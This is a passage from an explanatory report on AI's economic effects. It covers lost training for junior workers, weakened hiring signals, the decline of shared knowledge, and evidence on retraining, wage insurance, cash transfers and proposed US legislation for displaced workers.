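Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the layoff trap, because technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. The American economy did not show this pattern in late 2026, when layoffs were rare and profits had grown faster than wages over the previous decade. This is only weak evidence against the trap, because profits in the ten-firm example still rise a little despite the excessive automation. If displaced workers in that example replaced none of their income, profits would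 fall by about $4,060 per original job.

Early data may not show which of several possible equilibria an economy is heading for. Wang and Wong point out that an economy heading for the some-AI state can look exactly like one heading for unbounded AI. Comparing similar regions or countries that have ended up with different arrangements is more informative, and so is trying a temporary policy. If a two-year hiring subsidy changes what employers do and the change outlasts the subsidy, they were probably stuck in a worse equilibrium. If they revert when the subsidy ends, either the new arrangement was no better for them or there is an externality, which would need a permanent correction.

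New companies can provide evidence of lock-in because they haven't invested in the old way of working. If they organize work differently and do well, established firms may be keeping the old arrangement only because they have already paid for it. Researchers can also ask employers whether they would change a practice on their own, and whether they would if their competitors did too. If many would change only alongside their competitors, that would suggest a bad equilibrium, though some employers may say they would change and then not do it.

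## Three possible lasting side effects

Some kinds of work produce something valuable as a by-product. Junior lawyers who review contracts also learn skills they will need as senior lawyers. Applicants who write careful letters also show employers how able and interested they are. When programmers ask questions on a public website, the answers stay there for others to use. If AI does this work well, the by-product may disappear, because nobody was paying for it separately. The loss could last, as in other bad equilibria, because each person still gains by using AI.

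### How beginners pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the workers once they are trained. Many professions get around this by training beginners in exchange for their labor. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a law firm that can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which covers both the associate's salary and the cost of training. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) show that apprentices who have little cash and can leave at any time work inefficiently hard for low or no wages in exchange for their training.

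Suppose a junior costs a firm $80,000 a year in salary and $40,000 in supervision, and brings in $130,000 from routine work. AI then takes over most of that work, so the junior brings in only $70,000. The firm now loses $50,000 a year, or $150,000 over three years of training. The training may still be worthwhile for society, for instance if it makes the junior $80,000 a year more productive for the rest of a career. But once the junior is trained, the firm has to pay the going rate for those skills or lose the junior to a rival. The junior could cover the firm's loss by accepting a salary of $30,000 during training, but few people can afford to live on that or borrow the difference.

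Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when such careers survive. Their answer depends on the "expertise leverage ratio," the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training takes as long as it did before AI and is at least as profitable. If it is below *e*, seniors have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

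A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose an apprentice works for nothing but can leave at any time, and the interest rate is *r*. The apprentice stays only if finishing the training is worth at least as much as leaving now. The master therefore has to hold some knowledge back, so that with *s* years to go, the apprentice's output is

output of a fully trained worker × e^(−*r* × *s*).

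Over *T* years of training, the master receives work with a present value of *T* × e^(−*r* × *T*) times a trained worker's yearly output, where *r* is the interest rate. This value is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ *r*, or ten years at 10% interest. With training of that length, the apprentice starts at 1 ÷ *e*, or 37%, of a trained worker's output. AI that performs below that level replaces only work the apprentice would never have done. If AI performs above that level, the master has to start the apprentice at a higher level, which leaves less to teach.

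| AI's output, compared with a trained worker's | Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Master's gain, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10 years | unchanged |
| 50% | 2 | 6.9 years | −6% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 years | −51% |

The master's gain from training falls slowly at first and then quickly, so firms might keep training people for years after AI passes the threshold, then stop abruptly. Apprentices benefit from shorter training as long as firms still offer it.

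The table assumes that AI doesn't help trained workers. If it does, their output rises, and so does the ratio. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo calling this "a race between the two." AI takes over the menial work that juniors do in exchange for training, but it also makes advanced juniors more productive and gives them more to learn.

### When beginners learn from weaker mentors

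Training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, the practical judgment that people learn by working alongside an expert and cannot fully write down. In the 2026 revision's model, each expert needs several beginners for routine work, and each beginner eventually becomes as skilled as their mentor. Skill grows over time because the best experts each train more than one successor, while the weakest train nobody. If machines take over some routine work, the best experts hire fewer beginners, and the other beginners learn from less skilled mentors.

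In Ide's numerical illustration, automation reduces the number of beginners per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, partly because machines are twice as productive as beginners at these tasks. But in each later period, output falls by a further 16% relative to the path without automation, so the gain is gone after three periods.

The best experts have too little reason to prevent this, because the most they can charge a beginner for training is the beginner's whole wage. Ide notes that the consulting firms McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group accept about 1% of applicants or fewer. If the rejected applicants could borrow enough to pay for a place, such firms might keep more junior positions. Whether automation does more harm than good depends on how much weight society gives to future income.

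The 2025 version of the paper includes a rough estimate of the effect on growth:

fall in yearly growth, in percentage points = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/*θ*))^(*θ*/*T*)].

Here *g* is growth before AI (2%), *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65%). *θ* measures how much experts differ in skill (0.5), and *T* is the number of years people spend as novices (20). Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers growth by about 0.05 points a year, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 points.

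Ide combines these figures with two published forecasts of AI's one-time productivity gain. If the gain is 0.71%, it disappears within 15 years, and by 2100 output is 2.7% lower than it would be without AI. If the gain is 7%, it disappears within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14.2% lower. Ide presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that AI only automates entry-level work and never speeds up innovation.

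AI could also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and take on more beginners in total. When Ide adds this possibility to the model, it can reverse the result, but not for "so-so" technology, which saves experts very little time. Automating tasks that teach beginners nothing does not harm training either.

The evidence that this is already happening is indirect. The decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fits the theory, but AI may not be the main cause, and a fall in employment does not directly measure a loss of expertise. Ide cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* describes how AI systems are streamlining or taking over research,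 documentation, basic coding and other routine work that beginners used to learn from.

Research outside AI offers stronger evidence that early jobs matter. Ide cites Paul Oyer's finding that economists who graduated into a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less even years later. Emanuel and co-authors found that young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Nobody has yet shown that AI is moving beginners to worse mentors.

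### Whether AI can teach instead

AI might replace some of the training it takes away. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning classroom. However, the researchers tested the students right after the lessons and did not test them again later without the tutor. The tutor also made students work through the reasoning themselves, whereas a junior with a deadline is more likely to ask AI for the finished answer. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned some participants to use AI and found that these participants developed fewer of the skills they would need to advance in their careers. Medical educators worry about "never-skilling," in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never learn to do the task themselves.

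Ide also considers AI assistants that give people expert-level advice. These assistants partly make up for missing training, because someone who learned too little as a beginner can consult one later. But they also give beginners less reason to learn.

The training problem would be worst if AI could do junior work but not senior work for a long time. It would therefore be more serious in the normal-technology scenario than in one where AI quickly surpasses people at everything, because a shortage of trained experts would matter much less in the second case. It would also take years to show up in productivity figures. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who built their judgment before AI existed.

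The most direct remedy is to share the cost of training. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and competing firms could also fund training jointly. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for an extended period afterward, which shifts the cost to them. If Ide is right, a subsidy for each junior job would not be enough, because who trains the junior also matters. Ide suggests subsidizing junior positions with good mentors, or taxing or limiting some tools that automate entry-level work. But a government would struggle to tell which mentors are good and which tasks teach something.

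### When a good application stops meaning much

Employers cannot observe ability directly, so they look for things that able people do more easily, as the economist Michael Spence explained in 1973. Suppose a tailored application is worth $12 to an applicant because it raises their chance of getting a short job. An able applicant can write it in 15 minutes, while a less able applicant needs an hour. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the application costs the able applicant $5 and the less able applicant $20, so only the able applicant writes one. If AI can write it for almost no cost, both will send one, and the employer will learn nothing about their ability from it.

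Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with data from Freelancer.com, a large website where employers hire people for one-off digital tasks. They studied coding jobs, for which workers submit a short proposal and a price, usually between $30 and $250. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal matched the job description. They used click records to measure how long each worker spent on the proposal and to see whether the worker used the AI writing tool the site introduced in April 2023.

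Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Once the models were common, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job.

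These changes don't show who lost work as a result, because AI also changed what workers could do and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before language models, and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability got hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

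The able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more. Without a way to show why they were worth it, they lost jobs to cheaper competitors. The other information employers had, such as workers' reputations on the website, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

The overall economic loss was small, and able workers were harmed most. Average wages fell by 5% and employers filled 1.5% fewer jobs, but workers saved the time they used to spend writing proposals. Workers' total gain from the market fell by 4%, while employers' rose by less than 1% because lower wages made up for less able workers. Their combined gain fell by 1%.

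The simulation probably overstates the lasting effect on who gets hired, because employers in it don't look for new ways to judge applicants. It also leaves out the possibility that AI narrows differences in ability by helping weaker programmers more. A website for small coding jobs may also be a poor guide to permanent jobs, for which employers usually hold interviews.

### What could replace the application

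An individual employer still gains by finding a better worker, even if employers as a group don't. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers value a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. A supervised test costing $50 per hire might be worthwhile for a $250 job but not for a $30 one. For a permanent job, where a bad choice can cost years of salary, employers can afford to check much more carefully. The loss of information from applications is therefore more likely to last in markets for short, cheap jobs.

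The substitutes also favor different people:

- **Tests** can help able people who have no connections. But AI can also complete a test that applicants take at home, so the employer has to supervise it. Long unpaid trial tasks favor people who can afford to work for free.
- **Referrals** favor people who already know someone at the firm. Immigrants and people whose families have never done office work usually have fewer such contacts.
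- **Credentials** favor people who could afford the right education. If employers rely on degrees more, some students will stay in education longer just to prove their ability, which costs far more than writing a letter.
- **Reputation** favors people who already have work. A newcomer can't get a first review without a first job.

Apart from tests, all of these tend to favor insiders. Employers could therefore regain their old ability to find able workers while able outsiders still have a worse chance than before. Beginners would suffer most, since they would have no reputation and no junior job in which to earn one.

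One remedy is to restore a limit on applications that AI cannot remove. If a website let each worker apply for only ten jobs a week, an application would show interest in the job, though not ability. An independent organization could also run supervised tests whose results every employer accepts. Applicants would then take one test instead of twenty, and even employers hiring for small jobs could use the results.

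### Questions that nobody else can read

When a programmer solves a rare problem and explains the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, thousands of others can use it. If the programmer asks an AI privately instead, they may solve the problem just as well, and the AI company may learn from the conversation, but other people can't find or correct the answer.

Activity on these sites has fallen. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) cite strong evidence from del Rio-Chanona and co-authors that people turned to AI for the same help. They also cite Lyu and co-authors, who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

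Many questions on such sites repeat older ones, and little knowledge is lost when AI answers those, so a 25% drop in activity doesn't mean a 25% loss of knowledge. The drop matters if people also stop posting new problems and solutions, such as how to fix a bug in software released last month. AI systems need those posts too, because they learn much of their information from public text.

### When shared knowledge could collapse

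In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People usually learn both at once. They study mainly to solve their own problems, but in doing so they also add a little to what everyone knows. When AI gives accurate advice about particular cases, people have less reason to study, so they contribute less to general knowledge.

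General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes. In the model,

1 ÷ next period's knowledge = 1 ÷ (current knowledge + new contributions) + change in the world.

Suppose current knowledge and new contributions are both 5, and the change is 0.1. Knowledge then stays at 5, because 1 ÷ 10 + 0.1 = 1 ÷ 5. If AI cuts contributions to 2.5 and they stay there, knowledge gradually falls by about a fifth, to 3.9, but does not collapse.

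Knowledge collapses only if people's contributions keep shrinking. This can happen because studying a particular case is less useful to people who understand less in general. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that people cut their learning effort by more than 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%.

The number 4 comes from comparing how fast people's actual effort and the effort needed to maintain knowledge fall as knowledge shrinks. When very little knowledge is left, halving it cuts the effort needed to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, actual effort falls only by half, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, too little to maintain even the smaller stock, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

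With an elasticity above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy, a community keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with enough; otherwise it loses all of it. The amount it needs to start with rises as AI becomes more accurate. Above that accuracy, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge, and even excellent personal advice becomes useless. With an elasticity below 4, communities don't lose all their general knowledge in this way, but better AI still reduces it, and extremely accurate AI can still leave people worse off in the long run.

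This last result depends on the assumption that advice about a particular case is worth nothing without general knowledge. That may be true for a doctor who has to interpret the advice, but it is less plausible when AI does the whole task. For example, a traveler can follow directions from a phone without knowing how to read a map.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption looks weak, because AI already helps scientists design new proteins, an example Acemoglu and colleagues give themselves. They show that if AI can produce some general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it can still shrink unless AI is a perfect substitute for human learning. AI may also be better at designing proteins than at finding out what is wrong in a particular hospital or factory.

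Critics have other objections. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know. He also objects that it gives everyone the same preferences, when some people study a subject because they enjoy it. If even a few people went on learning and sharing regardless of the reward, the model's knowledge stock could not fall to zero. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) accepts a similar limit for professions with mandatory training, where AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it.

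The remedy with the fewest drawbacks is to make it easier for people to share what they learn. In the model, better public forums, professional networks and open archives always help, because they make each person's effort useful to more people. But in very large communities the protection grows slowly, with each tenfold increase in size raising the AI accuracy the community can tolerate by the same fixed amount.

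Acemoglu and colleagues also consider limiting AI itself. As the Stone Center describes it, the best policy would temporarily ban AI that gives personalized advice, until general knowledge has recovered, and then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. A regulator would also have to make medical or financial advice worse on purpose, based on an elasticity that nobody has measured. The cap would be hard to set. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a small mistake could do great harm.

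In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back to the public. In their model, systems trained on local or specialized information reliably improve what people learn, but replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This is an argument for keeping specialized sources even if one general chatbot is more convenient.

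### Which danger has the best evidence

The three cases differ in how far the evidence reaches from a change in behavior to a lasting harm.

| Rank | What researchers have observed | What only models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring | Tailored proposals stopped predicting good work on one freelancing website | Able workers get hired 19% less often |
| 2. Training | Fewer young workers in exposed occupations, for disputed reasons | Growth falls by 0.05 to 0.35 points a year |
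| 3. Shared knowledge | Less activity on Stack Overflow and parts of Wikipedia | General knowledge shrinks or disappears |

Hiring comes first because Galdin and Silbert observed the signal and the quality of the work, before and after the change. Training and shared knowledge are harder to rank because each has stronger evidence on a different point. AI's effect on public question-and-answer sites is better established than its effect on junior hiring. But research on earlier generations shows that a worse start can harm people's skills for years, while no one has shown that less activity on these sites has left people knowing less.

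Ranking the three by potential damage would almost reverse the order. The simulated loss from worse hiring is 1% of the gains in one market, while a collapse of shared knowledge would affect nearly every decision people make. Hiring is also the most likely of the three to correct itself, because an employer who finds a better way to judge applicants gets better workers. By contrast, when a firm trains a beginner or a programmer publishes a solution, most of the benefit goes to someone else.

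## Help for displaced workers and what it achieves

A program for displaced workers can replace their lost income, speed their move to new work, or keep demand for labor high so that there are jobs to move to. Each aim suits a different situation. A clerk who will find a similar job in three months mainly needs income until then. A bookkeeper whose skills employers no longer want needs new ones. If several qualified people compete for every opening, training another mostly changes who gets the job, so the economy needs more openings.

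Some losses are hard to repair in any of these ways. For example, training can't restore the extra pay a worker earned through seniority or a union, so the only direct remedy is compensation.

### Retraining

From 1962 to 2022, the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for their training and for up to three years of unemployment benefits while they trained. Its effect is hard to measure because recipients had often lost their jobs in declining industries and might have done badly anyway.

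Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by using the way the Labor Department handled applications. It assigned each group's application to an investigator more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more than others, so similar workers had different chances of getting help. Workers accepted into TAA earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, partly because more of them stayed in the labor force, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. An official evaluation by two research firms found instead that participants still earned less than similar workers after four years. That evaluation had to match people by their recorded characteristics, so Hyman's design is more convincing.

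*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.9 million periods of training funded by the main federal training law between 2012 and 2024. It compares trainees with similar people who received only help with their job search. The AI-exposed workers in the study were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to a Harvard Gazette interview (2025).

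Training raised the earnings of people from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moving into less exposed occupations. In the August 2025 version of the paper, exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. This is evidence against the popular advice to retrain for work with AI, at least for people in low-paid jobs.

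The same version attributes the gains to the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Employers were hiring slowly in late 2026, so the $3,000 figure may now be too high. The comparison also relies on matching, and people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 or older as an alternative to training. It covered up to half of the difference in pay for up to two years, so someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 could get $5,000 a year. Unlike unemployment benefits, the payments start when a person finds work, which gives people a reason to search harder and accept a job sooner.

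Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and measured the effect by comparing those just over the age limit of 50 with those just under. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which can draw people out of work. To account for this, they made the same comparison among laid-off workers whose TAA applications the government had denied.

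Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just too young for the program. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. That was about a quarter more than the younger group's average of $68,630. Almost all of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no evidence that eligible workers settled for lower-paid jobs, and calculated that extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the program's cost.

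Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, though, so wage insurance did not steer people toward growing industries the way some supporters had hoped. The younger workers could still get training and extended benefits, so the study doesn't compare wage insurance with no help. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

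The largest uncertainty is how wage insurance would work at a larger scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If most displaced workers had wage insurance, some employers might offer less. A program's rules also affect its results. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the gap but had modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Even so, the American evidence justifies Tawil's recommendation that governments design and test such programs now, while forecasts of AI's effects still differ so much.

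### Job-search help and the people it displaces

Helping people search for work is cheap, and it usually gets them jobs faster. But a helped worker may take a job that someone else would have gotten. Suppose 100 people compete for 10 jobs, and a program helps 50 of them. The helped group gets 7 jobs and the other group gets 3. A trial comparing the two groups would show that helped people were more than twice as likely to get a job, even though the program didn't change the total number of people with jobs.

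Bruno Crépon and co-authors (2013) designed a French experiment to test whether helping some job seekers hurts others. They randomly divided the areas of 235 public employment offices into five groups, in which the program offered help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible job seekers. Those eligible were young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. If the program didn't hurt the people it left out, they should have done equally well whether or not their neighbors received help.

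After eight months, graduates who had received help from the program were more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. But the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of graduates who had not received help. Their losses were larger where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with each other. Crépon and co-authors conclude that the program had very little net benefit.

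In an experiment in two Danish counties, early meetings, job-search courses and compulsory activities cut participants' median time out of work from 14 weeks to 11.5. Pieter Gautier and co-authors later compared these counties with the rest of Denmark and found that the program had made it take longer for people outside it to find work. They estimate that extending the program to everyone would reduce overall welfare.

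Helping one worker find a job can take that job from another. This should matter less when employers have many vacancies, because filling a vacancy faster then doesn't take it from anyone else. It would matter most if AI reduced hiring in several office occupations at once. Retraining can have the same problem, although someone who moves from a crowded occupation into one with shortages reduces competition for those who stay.

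### Cash without conditions

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income, by Eva Vivalt and co-authors (2024), gave 1,000 low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. In the first results, the larger payment reduced labor force participation by 2 percentage points, working time by a little over an hour a week, and yearly income, not counting the payment, by about $1,500. A revision raised the estimated drop in participation to 3.9 points and the drop in income to about $2,000.

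So recipients were still much better off financially, and most kept working. The payments did not help them find better jobs, though supporters had hoped a financial cushion would. In a smaller German trial, with results published in 2025, about 100 people received 1,200 euros a month for three years and worked as much as the comparison group.

Neither trial selected people who had just lost a long-held job, so neither shows how a displaced 50-year-old would respond. Both also covered too few people to affect wages or the number of jobs. American cities have run many smaller pilots, but politicians may decide whether these programs continue before there is enough evidence to judge them. *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026) reports that cities in 35 states followed an early California pilot and that Republicans then tried to ban such programs.

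### What Denmark combines

Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily. In return, workers who have joined an unemployment insurance fund can draw benefits for up to two years, at up to 90% of their earlier pay, capped at roughly $3,000 a month. They have to look for work and take part in training or other activities. This combination, which economists call "flexicurity," protects workers' incomes rather than their jobs.

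Antoine Bertheau and co-authors (2023) applied the same method to records from seven European countries and found that displaced workers had the smallest earnings losses in Denmark and Sweden. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large, mainly because fewer people found new jobs. The comparison doesn't prove that flexicurity is the reason for Denmark's small losses. Sweden protects permanent employees more strictly than Denmark does, and its displaced workers do about as well, so easy dismissal doesn't seem essential.

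Svend Jespersen, Jakob Munch and Lars Skipper (2008) found that subsidized jobs with private employers in Denmark raised participants' later employment and earnings enough to cover the program's cost. They also found that classroom courses had no significant long-run effect and lost money.

Longer education worked much better in a study of Danes who could no longer do physical work after an accident. Anders Humlum, Munch and Pernille Plato found that those who took a degree moved into office jobs and earned 25% more than before the accident. AI may require workers to move in the opposite direction, from office work into care or skilled trades, and nobody has shown that such moves pay as well.

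### One worker under different rules

Suppose a 45-year-old office worker loses a job paying $70,000 a year and is offered one paying $50,000. If the $20,000 gap lasted until the worker turned 65, the lost pay would total $400,000, without discounting later years. The table leaves out taxes and uses simple rules, some based on the programs above.

| Program | Rule | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
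| Unemployment insurance | Half of old pay for up to 26 weeks | $17,500 for six months without work; nothing after taking the job |
| TAA wage insurance | Half of the gap, up to $10,000 in total, from age 50 | Nothing at 45; $10,000 at 50 |
| Retraining | A year without pay, then $3,000 more per quarter | $12,000 a year more, after giving up $50,000 |
| Job-search help | A job at the same pay 2.5 weeks sooner | About $2,400, once |
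| Guaranteed income | $1,000 a month for three years | $36,000, whether or not the worker takes the job |
| Danish benefits | $3,000 a month for up to two years | Up to $72,000 while out of work |

The old wage insurance rules would have excluded this worker for being under 50. Even at 50, the worker would have reached the payment limit after one year and recovered only a quarter of the pay lost over two years. An offer of $51,000 would also have disqualified the worker, because the program excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. Without the age limit and the caps, wage insurance would pay this worker $20,000 over two years.

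Retraining is the only option in the table that could close much of the gap for long, but it is also the riskiest. If it raises earnings by $12,000 a year, the worker makes up the lost $50,000 in just over four years. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 a quarter, that takes twelve and a half years. If the gain shrinks steadily to zero over ten years, as it roughly did under TAA, the worker comes out about $10,000 ahead with the larger starting gain and $30,000 behind with the smaller one. Unemployment benefits during the course would shift much of this risk to the government.

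The guaranteed income covers 60% of the gap for three years, but it costs far more per displaced worker because everyone else receives it too. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost over $3 trillion each year.

### Cash or full employment

In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that governments should respond to job losses by creating jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, criticizes plans to give every American an equal payment, whether as a basic income, a dividend or shares in AI companies. He accepts that the country would need to share large AI profits widely. But he thinks these plans undervalue the purpose and social connection people get from work, and would use up money that could create jobs in care, education and public services.

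His economic argument is that workers gain bargaining power when employers compete for them. Davis and von Wachter's figures support this. Displaced men lost 1.4 more years of earnings when unemployment was high than when it was low. A worker earning $70,000 a year would lose an extra $98,000, nearly ten times the maximum that TAA wage insurance paid. Part of the difference may reflect who loses a job in a recession, but even half of it would exceed what most programs pay. A strong labor market also helps people no program has identified.

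Sperling also cites a finding that people who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, a public works program of the 1930s, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. The finding is mostly about unskilled young men, so it applies more to people who can't get a first job than to displaced accountants.

The case for cash starts with the fact that most Americans have no job at any given time, as Bruenig (2026) points out in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. They include children, old people and full-time caregivers. Rich countries already know how to support them, and technology that raises output makes this easier to afford. On this view, job loss is a distribution problem that familiar programs such as unemployment benefits and public health care can solve.

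Cash is also simpler to deliver. Sperling himself recalls that President Roosevelt's aides thought checks could be much cheaper than public jobs, which required housing, transport and supervision. Suppose a public job in elder care costs $60,000 a year and a cash benefit costs $30,000. The job is the better use of money if the care, plus whatever the worker gains from working, is worth at least the extra $30,000. That seems achievable where families can't find care, but not if the government created the job just to keep someone busy.

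Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* recommends combining a negative income tax with targeted support for industries. A negative income tax pays people with low incomes, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. If the payment started at $12,000 for someone with no earnings and fell by 30 cents for each dollar earned, it would reach zero at $40,000 of earnings. It would protect the office worker from poverty during a long job search, but pay nothing once the worker took a job paying $50,000.

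Sperling objects to equal payments for everyone, while Bruenig mostly defends help for people who can't earn, so they disagree less than they appear to. If AI spreads gradually and human work stays necessary, full employment is still possible and should come first, with cash for people between jobs or unable to work. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, governments would have to pay for more and more jobs that employers don't need to maintain full employment, and the argument for cash would be much stronger.

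### People who were never laid off

Most of these programs help people only after a layoff. Unemployment insurance normally requires recent earnings, and wage insurance requires a previous wage to compare with the new one. A graduate who can't find a first job has no earnings record to meet either requirement. This is a serious weakness, because slower hiring is the main way young workers in exposed occupations have been hurt. Freelance translators who lose customers, and employees whose hours or pay fall, can also go without help.

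Proving what caused a job loss is another barrier. TAA investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still relied heavily on their own judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved 60.6% of applications over the program's life. AI would be harder to identify as the cause because a company can adopt it, lose customers and reorganize in the same year. A program for everyone who loses a long-held job avoids these disputes but costs more.

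AI exposure alone is a poor guide to who needs help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* finds that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter are better placed than most to change jobs. Another 3.3 million workers are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. Programs could concentrate expensive help, such as long courses, on workers like these. For people who never got a first job, subsidized hiring, apprenticeships and a stronger labor market are more relevant than insurance.

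### Bills in the US Congress

American lawmakers proposed several such measures in 2026. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that many focus on training. All the bills below were still proposals when announced or reported that year.

- **Longer benefits.** Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released a draft in October. According to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, it would pay workers displaced by technology for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain, and extend ordinary benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. It faces long odds in a Senate where Democrats lack a majority.
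- **Higher benefits.** Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would replace at least 75% of earlier wages for 26 weeks and fund paid routes into work that depends on human judgment and relationships. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that it had no co-sponsors.
- **Dividends.** Roll Call describes a June bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half of the shares in large AI companies and use the returns for payments to the public and for services. It had no co-sponsors either.
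- **Public jobs.** Representative Greg Casar argued in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) for a mass employment program paid for by AI. A bill that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* would fund work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

The design of benefits can discourage a quick return to work. Under Kelly's bill, the office worker would receive 75% of $70,000 a year for 26 weeks, or $26,250, if no cap applied. The $50,000 job pays $25,000 over the same period. Adding wage insurance would make the job pay more than the benefit.

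Wyden's draft would make retraining less risky. If benefits replaced half of the old wage for a full year, the worker would receive $35,000 during the course, $15,000 less than the job would pay. A gain of $12,000 a year would make up the difference in 15 months. The draft would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The allowance could help graduates who have never had a job, if it doesn't require past earnings.

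Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator want the government to collect more information on how AI affects work. Data on hiring would be especially useful.

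## Whether slow change gives institutions time to adapt

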